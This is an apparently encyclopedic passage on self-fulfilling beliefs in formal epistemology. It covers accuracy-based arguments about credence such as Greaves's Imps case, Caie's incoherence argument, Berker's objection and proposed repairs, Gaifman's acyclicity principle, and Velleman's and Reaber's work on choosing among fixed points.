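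The deliberational version gives sensible answers to all the predictor cases, but not to the original Imps case. There, Emily's denial causes the children to come out, and knowing that she is about to deny the visible child gives her no reason to reconsider. According to Konek and Levinstein, Greaves thinks that any plausible way of putting accuracy first will endorse this bribe. She takes this as evidence that the ordinary idea of a rational belief is not that of a belief with the best results for accuracy.

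### Caie's argument against the probability axioms

In Imps, pursuing accuracy conflicts with the evidence of one's own eyes. In "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence", also from 2013, Caie argues that it can conflict with the probability axioms, which accuracy was supposed to support. His argument again uses sentences such as X, where X is the sentence "my credence in X is below 1/2".

Joyce compares the accuracy of two sets of credences in every possible world, including worlds where the person doesn't have those credences. As Campbell-Moore explains, Caie instead thinks a person should consider only how accurate a set of credences would be if she had them.

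Let *x* be a person's credence in X and *y* her credence in its negation. If *x* is at least 0.5, X is false, and her total score is *x*² + (1 − *y*)². Its minimum is 0.5² + 0² = 0.25, at *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 1. If *x* is below 0.5, X is true, and her score is (1 − *x*)² + *y*². With *y* = 0, this score approaches 0.25 as *x* rises towards 0.5 but never reaches it. So credences of 0.5 in X and 1 in its negation have the best possible score, although they add up to 1.5.

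To be consistent, she needs *y* = 1 − *x*. Her score is then 2*x*² if *x* is at least 0.5 and 2(1 − *x*)² if *x* is lower. Her best possible score is 0.5, which she gets with a credence of 0.5 in each. The table gives some of the options.

| Credence in X | Credence in its negation | X is | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | True | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.5 |
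| 1 | 0 | False | 2 |
| 0.49 | 0 | True | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 |

Joyce's argument would still count against credences of 0.5 and 1. The nearest consistent credences are 0.25 and 0.75, which would have a lower inaccuracy score whether X were false (0.125 instead of 0.25) or true (1.125 instead of 1.25). But a person who moved to 0.25 would make X true, so her inaccuracy score would rise from 0.25 to 1.125.

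Caie concludes that it is sometimes rational to have credences that break the probability axioms, because they get a person closest to the truth. He notes that the point isn't limited to self-reference. In Carr's version, Frustrating Handstand, a credence above 0.5 that you will succeed causes you to fail, and otherwise you succeed. The best pair of credences is therefore 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. This again scores 0.25, though here the credences add up to less than 1.

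The arithmetic is right, but anyone who follows the advice is certain that X is false and still has a credence of 0.5 in it. She can see that the credence is too high, and she keeps it only because lowering it would make X true. Carr thinks such cases don't favour either side, since the consistent options are unstable too.

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's test because, for some sentences, it would require a person to be wrong about her own credences or to have different credences in logically equivalent sentences. X can illustrate the second problem. "X and X" is true exactly when X is, but a person who considers just these two sentences scores 0.25 with a credence of 0.5 in X and 0 in "X and X", and at best 0.5 if her credences are equal.

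She also shows that the test can favour negative credences if nothing else rules them out. One example is the sentence N, "my credence in N is above −0.1 and at most 0.5". Among ordinary credences, the best is 0.5, which makes N true and scores 0.25. A credence of −0.1 would make N false and score only 0.01. Joyce's test would not favour −0.1, because 0 is closer to both truth values.

The accuracy argument was meant to explain why credences should lie between 0 and 1 and fit together. Under Caie's test, however, a person can have reason to hold almost any combination of credences, because a sentence can be true if they hold those credences and false if they hold others. One could accept this as a consequence of considering such unusual sentences, but Campbell-Moore prefers to judge candidate credences from the standpoint of the credences a person already has.

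### Berker's charge

Berker thinks the mistake is treating accuracy as a goal for beliefs to promote. He calls theories that do this "epistemic teleology", from the Greek word for an end. They start with something that is good for its own sake, such as having true beliefs, rank beliefs by how well they promote it, and derive what a person should believe from the ranking. Emily's denial ranks highest because it promotes accuracy better than anything else she could believe about the visible child.

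Moral theories with this structure almost always allow giving up some goods for the sake of others, and critics object that such theories therefore endorse harming one person to help several more. Berker argues that if rational belief had the same structure, we should expect it to allow trades between propositions, with truths about some making up for an error about another. But he thinks that nobody, including the theory's supporters, is willing to accept all such trades. He concludes that what people should believe doesn't depend on which beliefs it would be good to have.

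Such a bribe is possible without mind-reading children. Imagine a library that admits only people who are certain that the earth is flat. A visitor has a credence of 0.5 in each of fifty propositions that she could look up there. If she keeps her present beliefs, their total inaccuracy is 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. If she becomes certain that the earth is flat, her inaccuracy is 1 for that belief and 0 for the fifty propositions, which she can now look up. Her beliefs don't affect the facts in the books, but a false belief about the earth would still greatly improve her overall accuracy.

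Some trades seem reasonable, such as when a student with one free afternoon clears up fifty small confusions and leaves one larger mistake uncorrected. But she is deciding what to investigate, not what to believe on the evidence she has. Someone could also admire the library visitor for accepting the bribe, as Rinard might, without thinking that her new belief about the earth was well supported. Berker's objection is strongest against a theory of what makes a belief justified by the evidence, and weaker against a theory only of which beliefs someone who cares about accuracy would do well to acquire.

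Supporters could try to forbid the trades while keeping accuracy as the goal. Moral philosophers have developed several ways of building such prohibitions into theories about promoting the good, but Berker argues that none of them works for belief. One simple proposal is to judge each credence only by its own accuracy. Emily would then have to admit that the child is there, since denying it makes that credence as inaccurate as possible. But the patient with the weaker sugar pill has only one proposition to consider, and the proposal would still tell her to be certain either that something will happen when its chance is 0.8, or that it won't happen when its chance is 0.2.

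## Ways to repair or restrict the accuracy rule

The accuracy rule requires Emily to deny the existence of a child she can see, and the jumper in Leap to be certain about something his evidence leaves open. In response, some philosophers who want accuracy to explain rational belief have changed what the accuracy score covers or how it treats a belief's effects. Others would exclude such cases from the theory.

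### Counting every proposition

Greaves's sum in Imps covers eleven propositions, one for each child. But Emily also has credences in combinations of these, such as the proposition that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are both on the grass. If she accepts the bribe, that proposition is true, but she is certain it is false. In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue that the score should cover every combination, and that accepting the bribe then makes her less accurate overall.

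For example, a garden with one summerhouse child has four possible states. Each proposition corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions.

| State | Credence if Emily admits the visible child | Credence if she denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Both children are on the grass | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the visible child is | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the summerhouse child is | 0 | 1 |
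| Neither is | 0 | 0 |

If Emily admits the visible child, she is off by 0.5 on the eight propositions that are true in exactly one of the top two states, for a total of 8 × 0.5² = 2. If she denies it, both children will be on the grass, but she will be certain that only the summerhouse child is. Eight propositions are true in exactly one of the actual state and the state she is certain of, and she is off by 1 on each, for a total of 8.

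On Greaves's count, taking the bribe doesn't improve overall accuracy in this garden either, but it does with five summerhouse children. That case has 64 states and 2⁶⁴ propositions, too many to check individually. But Joyce and Weatherson prove that for consistent credences, the average squared error over all propositions is a quarter of the total squared error over the states.

If Emily admits the child is there, she gives a credence of 1/32 to each of the 32 states that include it. Her total squared error over the states is (31/32)² + 31 × (1/32)² = 31/32, or about 0.97, and her average over all propositions is about 0.24. If she denies the child is there, she gives a credence of 1 to a false state and 0 to the true one. Her total is then 2 and her average is 0.5, the worst possible for consistent credences. Adding more children doesn't change which is worse. With *n* other children, her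 total is 1 − 1/2*ⁿ* if she admits the child is there, which is always less than 1, and 2 if she denies it.

A weather forecast gives a reason for the wider count that doesn't depend on mind readers. Ankita is sure that one storm will come this week, with a 75% chance of Wednesday and a 25% chance of Thursday. Bojan is sure that every day will be dry. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Ankita's total squared error is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125 and Bojan's is 1, so she scores worse even though she was right that there would be a storm and he was wrong. If we score the three possible states (a storm on Wednesday, a storm on Thursday, no storm), her total is still 1.125 but his is 2.

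Joyce and Weatherson extend their result to many scores besides the Brier score, but they are careful about its scope. It applies when a bribe requires someone to become certain of a completely specific falsehood, and they suspect that smaller bribes will often still pay. Imps itself contains such a bribe. Suppose that Emily has a credence of *x* in the visible child and matches her other credences to the chances. With five summerhouse children, her expected total over the states is

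1 − (1 − *x* + 0.5*x*²)⁵(4*x* − 2*x*² − 1).

| Credence in the visible child | Expected total on Greaves's count | Expected total over all states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.97 |

This formula is lowest at exactly 0.5. So on the wider count, Emily does better to be undecided about whether a child in plain view is there than to believe that it is. With ten summerhouse children, the best credence that the child is there is about 0.4, and full belief is best only when there are one or two summerhouse children. The differences are small, but a rule of maximizing accuracy applies however small they are. The wider count rules out the flat denial that made Imps famous, but a milder version of the same problem remains.

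The wider count does not change the result in Leap, where the only relevant proposition besides success is failure. The expected total inaccuracy for the two is 2*c*(1 − *c*), which is still lowest at credences of 0 and 1, so the jumper must still be certain of either success or failure.

Joyce and Weatherson give a simpler example of a bribe that survives. Ankita has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, and she knows that these are their chances. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the other proposition will become certain. On the narrow count, this lowers her expected total inaccuracy from 0.34 to about 0.09. They point out that accepting the offer seems much less outrageous than denying the existence of a child one can see, and they doubt whether anyone could accept it. Both points are fair, but she would still have a credence of 0.91 that she knew should be 0.9.

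They also answer Berker's objection to trades between propositions. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. Joyce's accuracy argument implies that she should raise both to 0.5, which lowers her total inaccuracy from 0.52 to 0.5 whether or not it rains. But if it rains, her credence in no rain has become less accurate, so she has traded accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about the other. If such trades were always wrong, she could refuse to make the change, and the accuracy argument for the probability axioms would fail. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep the argument, but Berker, who rejects the goal of accuracy anyway, could look for a different defence of the axioms.

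### Judging the state of belief, not its adoption

Konek and Levinstein keep the ordinary score but use it differently. They distinguish a person's state of belief (her credences) from the act of adopting it. The act is good if it makes the world more like what she wants, while the state is good if it fits the world. If God believes that there is light, and the belief brings light about, the belief is valuable because it is true, and having made itself true adds nothing to its value.

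On their account, a person is irrational if she prefers another state of belief to her own, or if her evidence requires her to prefer one. She compares the states by scoring them against the same chances. If she knows her present credences have produced certain chances, she scores every candidate against those chances and ignores how they would change if her credences did.

The expected Brier score is (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *c* is the credence and *p* is the chance. Under the accuracy rule, *p* changes with *c*, but Konek and Levinstein's test holds *p* at the chance that a person's present credence produces. The best credence is then *p*, so her present credence passes only if it already equals that chance. The test therefore derives the demand for a fixed point from accuracy.

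If Emily accepts the bribe, she fails the test, because she knows that being certain of all eleven children would fit the facts better. She also fails if her credence in the visible child is 0.5. Each of the others then has a 0.75 chance of coming out, and if her credences match those chances, her expected total inaccuracy is 2.125. Given the same chances, a state that differed only in being certain of the visible child would have a total of 1.875. She passes only if she is certain of the visible child and has a credence of 0.5 in each of the others. Her expected total is then higher, at 2.5, but no other state would fit those chances better.

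In Leap, every credence passes the test. The table compares the test's results with the verdicts on the act of adopting a credence, for someone who cares only about accuracy. Those verdicts assume that credences must be consistent.

| Case | Most accurate credence to adopt | Credences that pass the test for states |
|---|---|---|
| Imps (the visible child) | 0 | 1 |
| Leap | 0 or 1 | Any |
| Weaker sugar pill | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
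| Promotion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promotion with a chance of 1 − 0.5*c* | 0.625 | 2/3 |
| X, "my credence in X is below 1/2" | 0.5 | None |

Konek and Levinstein argue that the verdict on states is the one that matters for rational belief, because adopting a credence for its effects is a practical decision, even if accuracy is all the person wants from it. They compare it to other acts that someone who cares only about accuracy could evaluate by their effects on accuracy, such as building a particle collider or reading her sister's diary. Leaving the diary closed may leave her without some true beliefs, but it doesn't make her beliefs irrational.

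They add a variation on Imps in which Emily can reach the same credences by either of two mental processes. If she uses one, the summerhouse children respond to her credence as before, but if she uses the other, each has an even chance of coming out whatever she believes. The value of denying that the visible child is there now depends on which process she uses, even though her resulting beliefs are the same. This supports their separation of the state from the act, because a judgment about what she believes shouldn't depend on how she came to believe it.

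The test needs a further principle. If Emily accepts the bribe, she is certain that there is no child in front of her, so by her own credences she is perfectly accurate. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that any consistent set of credences has a better expected score than every alternative when that same set supplies the probabilities. So Konek and Levinstein require her to use the chances she knows instead of her own credences wherever the two differ. They admit that this principle isn't fully general, since someone could design a bribe that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

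Their account also leaves some people with no acceptable credence. This happens with X, and it happens to Alice if her boss will promote her exactly when her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. Caie's inconsistent credences don't solve the problem, because anyone who has them should prefer a credence of 0 in X. Konek and Levinstein accept such dilemmas and say that they also arise in practical rationality. In their example, Betsy can press either of two buttons, and a sensor reads her preferences. The button she prefers pays her $50 and the other pays $100. If she has no preference, one particular button pays $10 and the other pays nothing. Whatever she prefers, she knows that she should have preferred something else.

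The account may disappoint someone looking for advice, because it specifies which states are acceptable but not how to reach one. In Promotion, Alice would prefer a different credence if she had any credence other than 0.5. Konek and Levinstein reply that she can still aim for 0.5, since it is the only credence she would be satisfied with once she had it. This answers the complaint for Promotion but doesn't help the jumper, because every credence would satisfy him.

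### Expected accuracy with and without consequences

Carr agrees that credences shouldn't get credit for their effects, but she thinks this undermines the usual explanation of why accuracy matters. She distinguishes two quantities that philosophers have called "expected accuracy". To find the consequentialist kind, a person supposes that she adopts the candidate credences and asks how accurate they would then be. To find the nonconsequentialist kind, she uses her present probabilities and ignores any effect of adopting the candidate. If *P*(*w*) is her present probability for the world *w*, and *I*(*c*, *w*) is the inaccuracy of credences *c* in that world, the nonconsequentialist expected inaccuracy of *c* is

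Σ *P*(*w*)*I*(*c*, *w*),

while the evidential form of the consequentialist kind replaces *P*(*w*) with *P*(*w*, given that she adopts *c*).

The two give the same result for the weather but not for Handstand, in which your chance of success equals your credence in it. Suppose your credence in success is now 0.5. The nonconsequentialist expected score of a credence *c* is 0.5(1 − *c*)² + 0.5*c*², which is lowest at *c* = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and rises to 0.5 at *c* = 1. By this measure you should stay at 0.5, the credence that conditionalization requires in Carr's example. The consequentialist expected score of *c* = 1 is 0, because you know that if you were certain of success, you would succeed.

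In Imps, the nonconsequentialist quantity also gives the sensible answer, provided that Emily starts from credences that respect what she sees. The calculation ignores how the other children respond to her credences, so she has no reason to move away from certainty about the visible child. Many arguments for the usual rules of credence seem to work because they ignore such effects too. Examples are the proofs that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy, which use the nonconsequentialist quantity, and Joyce's dominance argument.

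Carr argues that this quantity can't be the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs. If you know exactly what a quantity will be, your expected value for it should be that number. You know that certainty in Handstand would have an inaccuracy of 0, but the nonconsequentialist calculation gives 0.5. It includes worlds in which you fail despite being certain of success, even though your teacher's information excludes those worlds.

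According to Carr, the calculation evaluates a credence function as a mathematical object, a list of numbers attached to propositions. We can measure how close such a list is to the truth in any world, even one where nobody has those credences. This makes sense of the arithmetic, but it no longer explains why the person should care about the result. If she aims to have accurate beliefs, their accuracy in worlds where she doesn't have them seems irrelevant.

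She gives another example, about knowing your own mind. Suppose you think it equally likely that you will or won't have a certain credence tomorrow. If you also form an opinion tomorrow about whether you have it, you could be certain of the correct answer and get a perfect score of 0. But if you evaluate your options today, ignoring which credence you will have, certainty has an expected score of 0.5 and a credence of one half has 0.25. The nonconsequentialist rule therefore ranks being unsure about your own mind above being certain, even though you could have had a true belief without giving anything up.

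Carr sees a dilemma here. Consequentialist rules fit the idea that belief aims at truth, but they conflict with probabilism, conditionalization and the evidence. Nonconsequentialist rules keep these norms but can't explain them as ways of pursuing accuracy. She prefers the nonconsequentialist rules but says they still need a justification. She also thinks epistemic utility theory would have a great success if these rules turned out to describe what it is to believe what one's evidence supports.

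Konek and Levinstein answer with a comparison to buying a birthday present. You could make sure your partner gets what she wants by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. A better way is to pay attention to what she already wants and buy that. The pill might produce a closer match, but it does so by changing her wants to fit the present. They argue that rational belief likewise aims to match the world by fitting itself to the world, and that a person can pass up some accuracy without giving up that aim.

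This is a good answer to the charge that the aim of truth has disappeared, but it changes the aim. Emily now wants her beliefs to be accurate in an approved way rather than as accurate as possible, and a view about what belief is for determines which ways are approved. Carr's demand for a justification then applies to that view. Anscombe's detective makes that view attractive, but the detective's notes don't affect what the shopper buys, whereas in Leap there is no fact about the jump for the jumper's credence to fit until he has a credence.

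Fixed points raise a further difficulty, which Carr describes when she considers measuring a credence's distance from the chance instead of from the truth. Suppose that the chance of a proposition will be 0.5 higher or lower than your credence in it, except that if your credence is exactly 0.79, the chance will be 0.79 too. A credence of 0.79 is then the only fixed point. Carr denies that your evidence supports the proposition to that degree. Before you have that credence, it is hard to see why your evidence would support it. But once you have it, you know that the chance is 0.79, and any other credence would be inconsistent with what you know. The example shows that your evidence can make a credence correct once you have it, even if the evidence didn't support it beforehand.

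Carr also reports a reply that Joyce gave in a 2013 talk. Like Konek and Levinstein, Joyce separates the choice of a belief from the belief that results. He compares this to Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if she foresees that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if she foresees that you will also take an open box containing $1,000. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes. But if, before the prediction, someone offered her a pill that would make her take only the closed box, she should swallow it, even though she thinks taking only that box is irrational. Similarly, we might advise someone to adopt inconsistent credences because they would be more accurate, and still judge the credences irrational.

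Carr replies that this works less well in Handstand. The accuracy rule recommends being certain of success, and certainty is consistent, unlike Caie's credences. The only possible objection is that you became certain by ignoring conditionalization, so Joyce would have to both recommend and condemn the same change of mind. Konek and Levinstein avoid that contradiction because they allow every credence in Leap and Handstand. But they also allow credences that conditionalization forbids, so their repair doesn't recover all the norms that accuracy was supposed to explain.

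### Excluding a choice from its own reasons

Another response is to bar people from using the effects of a belief as reasons for it. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) defends a principle of this kind for choices, which he introduces with a paradox about a reward for being irrational.

Mr. Z offers Adam two boxes with $10 in each. Adam can take the left box or both boxes. Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another $100 if Adam acts irrationally, which means choosing one option while believing that another would bring him more. Without the bonus, taking one box would be irrational, so Adam considers taking one box to win the bonus. But if he expects $110 from it, taking one box is rational, and he won't get the bonus. Taking both boxes to win the bonus fails for the same reason.

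Adam might conclude that he can't win the bonus and take both boxes for their $20. But then taking one box looks irrational again, so it seems that doing so would have won him the bonus after all. Gaifman compares this to the liar sentence, which seems to become true as soon as we decide that it is neither true nor false. His solution is that Adam must leave the offer out of his reasoning, because it can't give him a reason to choose anything. The offer still has meaning, since Z would have owed Adam $100 if he had taken one box on a whim, against his own judgment.

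The general rule, the principle of acyclicity, is that a person's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option but not to the fact that she chooses it. Gaifman allows an exception for choices meant to communicate something, such as meeting a friend at the airport because you want her to see that you chose to come. He also derives from the principle that people who are still deciding shouldn't estimate how likely they are to choose an option.

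The paradox can also arise without any reward for irrationality. Eve is deciding whether to lend money to Clive. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of predicting how people behave, warns that Clive probably won't repay it and adds that Eve will lend it anyway. In Gaifman's figures, Eve first gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own 0.2, so lending has an expected utility of −0.86 and Eve should refuse. But refusing would make Cassandra's second prediction false and reduce the weight of her opinion to 0.7, which raises the expected utility of lending to 0.36. If Eve lends the money, the prediction comes true, the weight of Cassandra's opinion goes up, and lending looks like a mistake again.

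Under Gaifman's principle, Eve may use the warning about Clive but not the prediction about herself, because she can't treat her own decision as evidence about the expert guiding it. She therefore refuses to lend the money. The prediction will still count against Cassandra's record the next time someone asks her for advice.

Gaifman's principle yields definite advice for Adam and Eve because each has other reasons to act on. Adam knows that $20 is more than $10, and Eve has the warning about Clive. Extending the principle from choices to credences would help Emily in the same way. Her reason for denying that the visible child is there refers to the denial itself, since it is that the denial would bring the others out. Without that reason, she still has the evidence of her eyes, so she should believe that the child is there. She can then treat this belief as settled and conclude that each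 of the others has an even chance of coming out.

The jumper in Leap has nothing comparable. All he knows about his chance of success is that it will equal his credence. If he must ignore that, he has no information about the jump, and the principle gives him neither a recommendation nor a list of permitted credences. The same is true of the patient with the strict sugar pill, whose recovery depends only on whether she expects it.

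The principle forbids choosing something for the sake of choosing it, but allows choosing a state of affairs for its effects. So she can still legitimately choose to see the hypnotist because confidence cures headaches, with her future confidence as one of the results. Gaifman similarly says that people can bring about states of affairs but can't bring about their own reasons. Exclusion therefore needn't stop her from acquiring a useful belief, only from counting its usefulness, or its power to make itself true, among her reasons for holding it.

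### Reserving credences for what belief doesn't affect

A broader restriction would reserve probabilities for facts that a person's beliefs don't influence. The rationale is that the accuracy arguments for the probability axioms and conditionalization assume this independence. Where the assumption fails, one could say that the person is partly deciding what the fact will be, rather than being uncertain about it. For instance, whether you will go to the beach this evening seems more like something for you to decide than to estimate.

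In Imps, Emily would then have a credence about the visible child, whose presence doesn't depend on what she thinks, but none about the ten others, whose presence does. This removes the bribe, which depended on the accuracy of credences she no longer has. In Leap, the jumper would have no credence in success.

But people need such credences to make other decisions. Suppose the patient with the weaker sugar pill can buy a train ticket worth 10 units to her if she recovers and nothing otherwise. Her chance of recovery is 0.2 + 0.6*c*, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the ticket is worth between 2 and 8. She should buy it if it costs 1 and refuse it if it costs 9, whatever she expects. But if it costs 4, she should buy it only if her chance of recovery is above 0.4, and under the restriction she can't have an opinion about that. With a credence of 0.5, the fixed point, she would correctly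 value the ticket at 5 and buy it.

A nurse who knew what the patient expected could estimate the chance of recovery without difficulty. Under the restriction, the nurse could hold this opinion but the patient could not, even if the patient knew everything the nurse did. The restriction would also apply to much of ordinary life, since confidence affects how people do in interviews, exams and sports. Someone deciding whether to apply for a job has to estimate her chances, even though her estimate may affect how she comes across.

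One could soften the restriction so that it rules out only the usual justification of the probability axioms in these cases, not the credences themselves. That seems right, but the patient would then need another reason to keep her credences consistent and equal to the chances she knows. The argument from the Principal Principle gives her one that doesn't depend on accuracy as a goal.

### Letting the effects count

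The remaining response is to keep the accuracy rule unchanged and accept its results, including Emily's denial and Caie's inconsistent credences. Carr reads Caie and, with some qualification, Greaves as holding that if rational belief aims at truth, the effects of beliefs on their own accuracy have to count.

Someone who takes this view can point out that its critics Konek and Levinstein agree that if Emily cared only about accuracy, the best thing she could do would be to make herself deny that the child she sees is there. They object only to calling the resulting belief rational. So both sides give the same advice to a person who wants to know which beliefs to cultivate and doesn't care whether those beliefs are called rational.

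She could also say that Imps makes the bribe look worse than it is because the gain is so small. In a minute the summerhouse children will either come out or stay in, and Emily will see which. Accepting the bribe gives her better beliefs about them only for that minute, during which she denies what is in front of her. The gain is larger with the library that admits only people who are certain that the earth is flat. Suppose a visitor believes this for one day, looks up her fifty propositions, and gives up the belief the next morning. Her inaccuracy is 1 for that day and 0 afterwards, whereas if she stayed away it would be 12.5 every day.

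This defence adds up accuracy over time, which most accuracy theorists don't do. Joyce and Weatherson contrast ordinary consequentialism, which recommends painful exercise now for the sake of health later, with their own rule, which is to have the credences that best track the truth right now. They don't try to defend deliberate error today for greater accuracy tomorrow. But a person who counts the effects of her beliefs has no obvious reason to ignore the later ones. If later effects count, the visitor should accept the library's offer, and anyone should adopt a single false belief, however absurd, if it would lead to enough true ones. One can accept that consequence as advice about what to make oneself believe, but it is much harder to accept as an account of what the visitor's evidence about the shape of the earth supports.

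## Choosing among several beliefs that would each come true

A patient who takes the strict sugar pill can be certain that it will cure her headache or certain that it won't, and she will be right either way. But only the first belief gets rid of the headache. Her difficulty is an example of what Reaber calls the fixed point selection problem, which is to determine which fixed points a rational person's credence may equal when a dependence function has several, and whether it must equal a particular one.

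### Velleman's epistemic freedom

The philosopher David Velleman holds that the patient may believe whichever she likes. In Antill's reconstruction, Velleman argues that rules about evidence exist to help people reach the truth, so they may well forbid keeping a belief without evidence for it. But he sees no reason for them to forbid forming a belief without prior evidence, if the person has evidence that it would be true once she formed it. As soon as the patient expects a cure, her expectation and what she knows about the pill together give her excellent evidence that one is coming.

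She would have equally good evidence of failure if she expected to fail, so the evidence can't explain why she ends up with one belief and not the other. According to Velleman, the rules of evidence permit both beliefs, and she adopts the one she prefers.

Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and he applies the idea well beyond pills. As Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, Velleman takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do. Someone choosing a drink could correctly affirm either "I will have tea" or "I will have coffee", although the two can't both be true. Velleman thinks this helps explain what it is to be free.

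The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody can believe at will. He reasoned that if a man knew he had acquired a belief only because he wanted it, he couldn't regard it as true, so it wouldn't be a belief. Barbara Winters pointed out that this argument concerns what sustains a belief, not how it starts. The patient's expectation may start with a wish, and a moment later she can base it on evidence. This answers Williams in the case of the pill, but it shows only that the nature of belief doesn't rule out starting a belief this way, not that people can do it.

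### Must a belief answer to prior evidence?

Many philosophers reject epistemic freedom. Reaber names Cian Dorr, Rae Langton, Kieran Setiya and Sarah Paul among those whose opinions conflict with it. Velleman's critics insist that a rational person forms beliefs in response to evidence and on the basis of it. Velleman calls this a prejudice that people acquired by generalizing from cases where belief doesn't influence the facts. Reaber finds few arguments on either side. He offers two considerations in Velleman's favor but regards neither as decisive.

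Suppose that the strict pill responds to the patient's credence at noon, and that shortly before noon her credence in a cure is 0.3. This can be reasonable. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will be certain of a cure at noon and a 70% chance that she will be certain of failure, then by her own estimate the probability of a cure is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. But she can't rationally still have this credence at noon, because having it then guarantees failure. She has to move to 0 or 1 without new evidence. Reaber's first consideration is that rationality should at least permit her to become rational by making such a move, which he calls a spontaneous belief change.

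His second consideration is that a ban on such moves seems to serve no epistemic value. The patient does perfectly well on truth, accuracy and reliability at either fixed point, so the ban can't be serving any of those. A critic could answer that responding to evidence is valuable in itself, but this comes close to restating the ban. The answer would be stronger with a reason why evidence matters even when what is true depends on what the patient believes.

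*Permissivism and self-fulfilling propositions* offers such a reason. It argues that epistemic rationality is about tracking truths that don't depend on the mind, so it doesn't govern self-fulfilling beliefs. In support, it claims that these beliefs differ from others in how it feels to form them, in the norms that guide people when they form them, and in how they relate to evidence. If this is right, the strict pill is no counterexample to the thesis the paper aims to defend, that a body of evidence never permits more than one attitude to a proposition. But it is hard to draw the line between beliefs that rationality governs and those it doesn't. Recovery with the weaker sugar pill also depends partly on the patient's mind, and there a credence of 0.5 is plainly right and one of 0.9 plainly too high. If rationality governs her credence in that case, it is odd for it to stop governing it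 when recovery depends entirely on her mind.

### The King's Advisor

Reaber uses a story to test how close such believing comes to ordinary deciding. The king of Mars has captured you and made you his "advisor". Each morning he sends you a prisoner's case history to study. His mind reader then measures your credence that the prisoner will die, and the king has the prisoner executed with a chance equal to that credence. The dependence function is *f*(*c*) = *c*, as in Leap, so your credence always matches the chance.

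At first you probably couldn't make your credences match what you wanted for the prisoners. After many days, you might come to think of yourself as deciding each prisoner's fate while you looked at the file. Reaber asks whether you would be right to think so, and whether you would also be choosing what to believe. He compares the case to using a television remote. You can press 7 and so come to believe that you will be watching channel seven, and everybody accepts that belief as rational because an action comes between the choice and the belief. Velleman would ask why the action should affect whether the belief is justified. In a version where the king asks for your credence and you answer honestly, your answer is an action too. Reaber leaves these questions open.

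Suppose there are two advisors. The first tries only to predict. He has noticed that 30% of past prisoners died, so his credence is 0.3 every morning, and about three in ten prisoners continue to die. The second reads the file of a man he thinks is harmless, wants him to live, and becomes certain that he will. Both are right about the chances. The first advisor looks more like a forecaster, but his statistics only reflect his own earlier credences, so he has no better evidence about today's prisoner than the second does. He also lets people die when he would have liked to save them. It is hard to see what the second advisor has done wrong.

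Still, the advisor's position differs somewhat from that of someone with a remote control. A pessimist can press 7 while expecting the television to break down. The advisor can affect the outcome only through his belief, so if he badly wants a prisoner to live but can't stop expecting the worst, the worst will happen. He is deciding only to the extent that his belief follows his preferences.

*On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that, in the limit, an agent who models her own thinking well enough makes a decision whenever she predicts what she will do, so the difference between predicting and deciding may disappear. The practised advisor seems to be getting close to this.

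### What the usual rules for credences add

Perhaps nobody needs this freedom to choose, because the ordinary rules for credences already pick out one fixed point. The obvious candidate for such a rule is conditionalization, the rule for learning from new evidence.

Suppose a patient learns E, the news that her pill is of the strict kind. Before she learned E, her credence in a cure given E depended on how she thought she would react to it. That credence was 1 if she was sure she would react by expecting a cure, and 0 if she was sure she would react by expecting no cure. Conditionalization therefore does give an answer, which is that she should now believe what she expected to believe. This doesn't help someone who hadn't yet worked out what to think.

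Reaber argues that the answer can also be wrong. Suppose E describes a dependence function whose fixed points all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, with *f*(0) = 0.9. A woman is 99% confident she would react to E irrationally, by dropping her credence in A to 0 and leaving it there. Her credence in A given E is therefore about 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896. Now she receives E and, to her surprise, reacts rationally. She is almost certain she will stay rational until the measurement, so she knows the chance of A will be close to one half. Conditionalizing would give her a credence of about 0.9 in A, which she knows is about 50% likely.

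A defender of conditionalization could say that she learned not only E but also how she was reacting to it. Reaber replies that this makes the rule circular, because she would have to know her reaction before she could use the rule to find out how to react. Conditionalization might still serve as a check on the result, but it couldn't be how she reached it.

One could add a special rule, such as requiring her credence to be the fixed point closest to 1/2, or the one farthest from it. Such rules can't break every tie, and they may conflict with learning from experience. Someone who has faced many of these cases and always ended up at the fixed point closest to 1/2 should surely expect, before the next measurement, to end up there again. It would be strange if she then had to abandon that credence at the last moment. But Reaber points out that the same reasoning would let a person who has long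 missed the fixed points go on missing them, which can't be right. He is inclined to think there is no informative answer about which fixed point is rational, though he considers these arguments weak.

Accuracy favours some fixed points over others. At any fixed point, as in Leap, the expected Brier score is *c*(1 − *c*), which falls, and so improves, as *c* moves away from 1/2. The person whose credence fills the urn, with fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, should therefore avoid 0.5, but 0 and 1 are equally accurate.

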